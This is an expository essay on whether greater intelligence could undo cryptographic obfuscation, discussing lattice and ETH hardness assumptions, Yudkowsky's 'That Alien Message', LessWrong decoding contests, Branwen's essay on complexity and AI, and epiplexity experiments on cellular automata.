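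Of the results based on LWE, Vardi's strongest is the most vulnerable. If someone extended Hu's algorithm to errors of about √n, its running time of 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) would refute the assumption that solving LWE takes exponential time. The weaker versions would survive, because n/ln ln n eventually exceeds n^β for every β below 1. Refuting the version with β = 3/4 would require reducing the exponent to about n^(3/4), a far greater improvement than any of the year's subexponential algorithms achieved.

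Nobody has extended Anthropic's quantum attack to plain lattices, which lack the symmetry the attack depends on. Such an extension would do more damage. If it ran in time n^O(log n), it would refute all of Vardi's assumptions, at least for attackers with quantum computers. Klivans and Sherstov's theorem would still apply, because it requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it would guarantee far less.

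The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis means that an attacker can recover the n-bit seed of a local generator in time 2^o(n), because each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits and can therefore be written as a few k-SAT clauses. Daniely and Vardi's theorem on DNF formulas only requires that polynomial-time attackers fail, and the construction of indistinguishability obfuscation by Jain and colleagues only requires security against some subexponential running time, such as 2^(n^0.1). Neither requirement conflicts with the new algorithms.

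Blanc and colleagues' results are affected more. Their exponential lower bound for learners with too few examples no longer follows when 3-SAT is the hard problem, although the weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues defend would still support a nearly exponential bound. Their result that assumes only that some NP problems have no efficient randomized algorithm is unaffected. Ilango and Lombardi's assumption that satisfiability for circuits with n input bits takes nearly 2^n steps is also unaffected, because turning a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate. For a circuit with n² gates, solving the formula in 2^o(n²) steps may be no faster than trying all 2^n inputs.

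Indistinguishability obfuscation also depends on SXDH, which concerns elliptic curves with an extra operation called a pairing. The 256-bit curves in the NSA's guidance are a different type. Because the attack is undisclosed, outsiders can't tell whether it also works on curves with pairings. SXDH is therefore now the least certain of the four assumptions behind Jain and colleagues' construction.

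## Whether greater intelligence could undo deliberate obfuscation

The argument for thinking that a capable enough learner could undo any obfuscation is that the data determine the hidden pattern, and a better learner extracts more from the same data.

Both premises are often true. About 150 labels are usually enough to determine a 128-bit key, and some algorithms do learn far more than others from the same examples, as Gaussian elimination does with parities. But the conclusion also requires the gains to continue until the learner has recovered the whole pattern, with an amount of computation that some learner could carry out. This requirement is the part in dispute for a good cipher.

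### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" is a story about people who receive pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars, and work out that universe's physics. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* examines the story's claim that a superintelligence would think of general relativity early, but "perhaps not [as] the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". Yudkowsky's reason is that "the physics of our universe is not that complicated in an absolute sense". His claim is about thinking of the theory, which takes less evidence than establishing it.

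The essay measures efficiency against an ideal reasoner that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and has unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner could break a cipher with a short key by trying every key. The comparison therefore supports the premise that the data determine the pattern, but it leaves out the computation needed to find it.

Yudkowsky later made a related point about language models, which learn by predicting the next word of existing text. Some web pages contain a *hash*, a short scrambled code computed from a text by a function that is meant to be one-way, followed by the text itself. The writer starts with the text and can easily compute the hash, but a model predicting from left to right would have to invert the hash to get the text. Perfect prediction would therefore require abilities the writer didn't need, so human ability doesn't limit how hard the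 task can be.

Training can reward an ability that no feasible learner could acquire, so a model rewarded for inverting hashes will not necessarily learn to do it. Yudkowsky gave the similar example of text that lists a product of two primes followed by the primes, and said that GPT obviously would not manage to predict the primes when they are large.

### What the critics dispute

In 2022, readers of LessWrong, an online forum that hosts many of Yudkowsky's essays, argued about whether anyone could decode even an ordinary image file without knowing its format. One critic pointed out that there are 39,711 ways to divide 64 bits per pixel among four colour channels, and that the decoder would also have to work out the picture's width. However, a computer can try that many divisions quickly, and the decoder can check its guesses, because each pixel usually resembles the one below it when the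 width is right.

Encryption removes this kind of help, because after a good cipher has scrambled the picture, every guess at its width gives an image that looks equally random. A key with a single wrong bit also produces noise rather than a slightly blurred picture. One of the main defenders of Yudkowsky's claim accepted this, saying that images encrypted with a 1,024-bit key would probably defeat any superintelligence. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much a mind could infer from ordinary data.

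A different limit applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages for the same place. Forecasts lengthen only slowly as measurements improve. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days.

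Data encrypted with a short key still determine the answer, but data from a chaotic system may not. No measurement records the atmosphere exactly, for example, so a learner can't find the missing digits in the data. Heninger and Johnson add that a learner can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it can't predict the details, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

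### A test with an unexplained file

One LessWrong user set out to test the argument with *Contest: An Alien Message*, which gave readers a binary file and two weeks to find a short program that generates it. The aim was to see whether "bounded agents really stand a chance" at a task that would be easy for an ideal reasoner.

They solved it in two days. The file was a list of 2,095 numbers, beginning 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The program starts with the first three and reads along the list, one or two numbers at a time. If either of the next two numbers is above 2 or below −2, it adds half of the first one to the end of the list. Otherwise it adds three numbers: their product plus one, the first minus the second, and the second minus the first. For example, 0.65 is half of 1.3, and 0.675 is −0.5 × 0.65 + 1.

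The readers found the rule through small discoveries. An ordinary compression program shrank the file to 59 per cent of its size, which showed that it wasn't random. One reader recognized a standard computer format for decimal numbers and noticed that many numbers came in pairs with opposite signs. The winner noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones. Each discovery confirmed part of the answer before anyone had the rest. Another reader complained that the familiar number format had made the contest too easy.

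The follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program that took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author would have been "shocked if anyone solved this one", and thought the first file had been easy because each number was a simple function of two earlier ones. The two hidden programs were about the same length, so length was a poor guide to how hard they were to find.

Another participant hid a photograph of a bismuth crystal in an invented transmission format and added noise to the pixels. A reader worked out the format and the rule for adding the noise, but still needed about 465,000 bytes to record the noise itself, out of roughly 742,000 for the whole file. The reader pointed out that an ordinary random number generator might be breakable, which would remove most of those bytes, but that a cryptographic one might not be.

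### Do hardness results matter in practice?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hardness results are a poor guide to what an AI could achieve. The essay responds to the claim that AI will do only slightly better than humans because both face the same intractable problems. Many hardness theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, which an agent rarely needs. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in general, yet programs have solved this exactly for 85,900 cities, and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

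This reply doesn't apply to a good cipher. A key that is 99 per cent correct is almost useless to an attacker who doesn't know which bits are wrong, whereas a route that is 0.05 per cent too long is nearly as good as the best one. Cryptographers also look for problems that are hard for typical random keys, so an attacker can't rely on the average case being easy.

Branwen also points out that small advantages can add up. A chess program expected to win 94 per cent of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Advantages don't add up this way in an exhaustive key search, because trying a wrong key rules out only that key. A machine a million times faster than the one in the 128-bit example would still need about ten million years to try every key, and the owner could restore the original ten trillion years by adding only 20 bits to the key.

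The essay's best argument is that a capable agent can avoid the hard problem. It lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, such as intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, tapping private cables between data centres, and placing weaknesses in security software. Branwen concludes that a system's security seldom depends much on whether factoring is hard or one-way functions exist.

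Branwen's argument gives good reason to expect a highly capable agent to get at many secrets, so obfuscated data are unsafe around such an agent if it has access to the outside world. The argument gives little support to the claim that the agent could work out the pattern from the data alone, because an agent that steals a key has not learned the pattern from the data.

### Measuring the structure a learner can use

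Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that can test whether a better learner always extracts more. Suppose a learner has to describe some data X in two parts. One is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set and runs within a time limit T. The other is a code that picks out the actual data, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. Let P* be the program that makes the average total shortest:

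P* = the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E is the average over the data sets the source might produce. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure a learner with time T can use. The average length of the code is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount that still looks random to that learner.

A million alternating zeros and ones have little entropy or epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them all. A million coin tosses also have low epiplexity, because the best program just assigns equal probabilities, but they have high entropy, because the code has to list every toss. English text has more epiplexity, because a program that predicts it well has to contain a lot of information about the language.

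Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data look like the coin tosses to any efficient learner. If a pseudorandom generator outputs n bits and no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above ε, then

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. An efficient program that described the output in noticeably fewer bits could serve as a distinguisher, because no program can do that for truly random strings. The theorem therefore translates pseudorandomness into the language of description lengths, and adds no evidence that any particular generator is secure.

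The translation still shows how the premise about better learners fails. Suppose a million bits are generated from a 128-bit seed, and the only way to attack the generator is to try seeds. A learner with time to test 2^100 seeds would find the right one about four times in a billion, which would save, on average, less than a hundredth of a bit out of the million. A learner with time to test all 2^128 could describe the data with the generator's program and 128 further bits, but even enormous improvements that fell far short of that would gain almost nothing.

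### What the experiments measured

Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity in practice by training neural networks and measuring how much they learned. A rough estimate is the total, over the course of training, of the gap between the network's prediction error and its final level. This total is low for random data, because the error never falls, and for very simple data, because the error falls at once.

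Some of the data came from *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and eight bits are enough to specify one. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

| Rule | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
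|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast, then complete | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Low | High |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | High | Medium |

The three rules are equally short, so a simple law can produce data from which a network learns nothing. This weakens the argument that physics is easy to learn because its laws are simple. However, the result for rule 30 doesn't show that a more intelligent learner would fail on the same data. A learner that suspected a cellular automaton could find the answer in seconds by trying all 256 rules for up to 100 steps on a single example, which takes under half a million updates of a row.

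The same caution applies to a test of running rule 30 backwards. Networks predicted the row after eight steps as well as possible, but fell short when they had to recover the original row from the final one. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30 as believed to be one-way, but anyone who has the whole row can easily undo a step. Under this rule, a cell's new value is its left neighbour plus, modulo 2, the OR of the cell itself and its right neighbour. If an attacker tries each of the four possible values for two adjacent cells of the earlier row, the formula gives the next cell to the left, and so on around the ring. The networks' weaker performance in reverse therefore reflects their own limitations, much as their failures on long parities do.

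Another experiment was closer to a key search. The networks saw a row of 32 cells with the first h cells missing, and had to predict the row four steps later. They eventually predicted it as well as possible, but the computation needed grew exponentially with h, as if they were trying all 2^h ways to fill the gap. The program that generated the data did no such search, so the networks had to learn it themselves. Finzi and colleagues compare this to AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark about murder mysteries. A reader must solve the crime to predict the murderer's name, while the author could choose a murderer first and write the story around that choice.

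More computation can also reveal that complicated data have a simple source. In a test on rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly learned more and more about the moving patterns the rule produces. Networks that worked through the intermediate rows did worse at first, but above a certain amount of computation they suddenly did better, and their epiplexity dropped. They had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. A hidden rule can therefore remain unlearned through a long series of improvements and then become learnable. But this rule can be specified in only eight bits and takes little computation to simulate.

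### Reasons to doubt that obfuscation will hold

Some of the theorems guarantee only that a few members of a class are hard, though this limitation doesn't apply to pseudorandom functions. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow, and none guarantees that a 128-bit key is long enough. The attack that Claude found on HAWK-256 shows how suddenly a security estimate for a particular size can fall. An owner can respond with a longer key, as long as the computation needed for the attack still grows much faster than the computation the owner needs.

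The work needed to undo obfuscation doesn't have to grow exponentially to matter. Finzi and colleagues mention a 1978 construction by Ralph Merkle in which the attacker's work grows only as the square of the owner's. If the owner performs a billion operations, the attacker needs about a billion billion. A gap of this size might stop a learner with a laptop, but it wouldn't stop one with a large data centre.

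The learner may also know things that are not in the data. Attackers defeated many of the practical schemes this way, and intelligence should help most here. If a person chose the key by picking one of ten billion plausible passwords, a learner that guessed this could test them all in ten seconds at a billion per second, even though the key is 128 bits long. The bismuth photograph was similarly exposed, because once a reader had recovered the picture, a search engine could find a larger copy. But if the owner draws the key at random and keeps it private, knowledge of people and the world does not help the learner guess it.

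A more serious possibility is that the learner will discover a new algorithm. Gaussian elimination makes parities easy to learn, and AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so the best known attack shouldn't be treated as the best possible one. But if one-way functions exist, then some suitable keyed functions have no efficient learner, and greater intelligence couldn't find one. Whether one-way functions exist is a mathematical question, so the answer doesn't depend on how intelligent the learner is.

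In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method that runs all possible programs side by side, giving more time to the shorter ones, and checks every key they output against the examples. If any program can quickly find keys that fit the examples, Levin's method takes longer by at most a constant factor. In that sense, people already have a nearly optimal attack on every cipher whose keys they can check, but the constant is about 2^1000 for a program of 1,000 bits. A brilliant cryptanalyst can avoid that slowdown by thinking of the right program, which could decide whether a real cipher survives. But intelligence cannot provide this shortcut if every program that finds the keys is slow.

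Partial recovery may also be enough for an attacker. Someone who wants to know which of 40 people is in a blurred photograph doesn't need every pixel. One-wayness doesn't guarantee protection against this. Given a one-way function g, define a new function that takes two strings of equal length, outputs the first unchanged and applies g to the second. The new function is also one-way, since inverting it means inverting g, but it reveals half of its input. Pseudorandomness is a stronger property that does protect against partial recovery, so an obfuscator has to aim for it and apply it to everything the attacker might want to know.

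Nobody designed natural data to hide its structure, and it may contain far more usable structure than people or current models have found. The cryptographic results therefore don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. Likewise, a learner's success with the apple wouldn't show that it could break a cipher.

Finzi and colleagues measured how much structure networks of up to 160 million parameters could find when limited to 6 × 10^18 operations. The networks found the most in web text, less in chess games and the least in small photographs, where more than 99 per cent of the information appeared random. Some of that is probably real noise, while some may be structure that a better learner could use. A low measured value isn't enough to tell the two apart, but more computation usually reveals structure in some of what had appeared random. Web text also contains passages that people deliberately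 made unpredictable, such as hashes and randomly generated access keys, and a better model of the world would help very little in predicting them.
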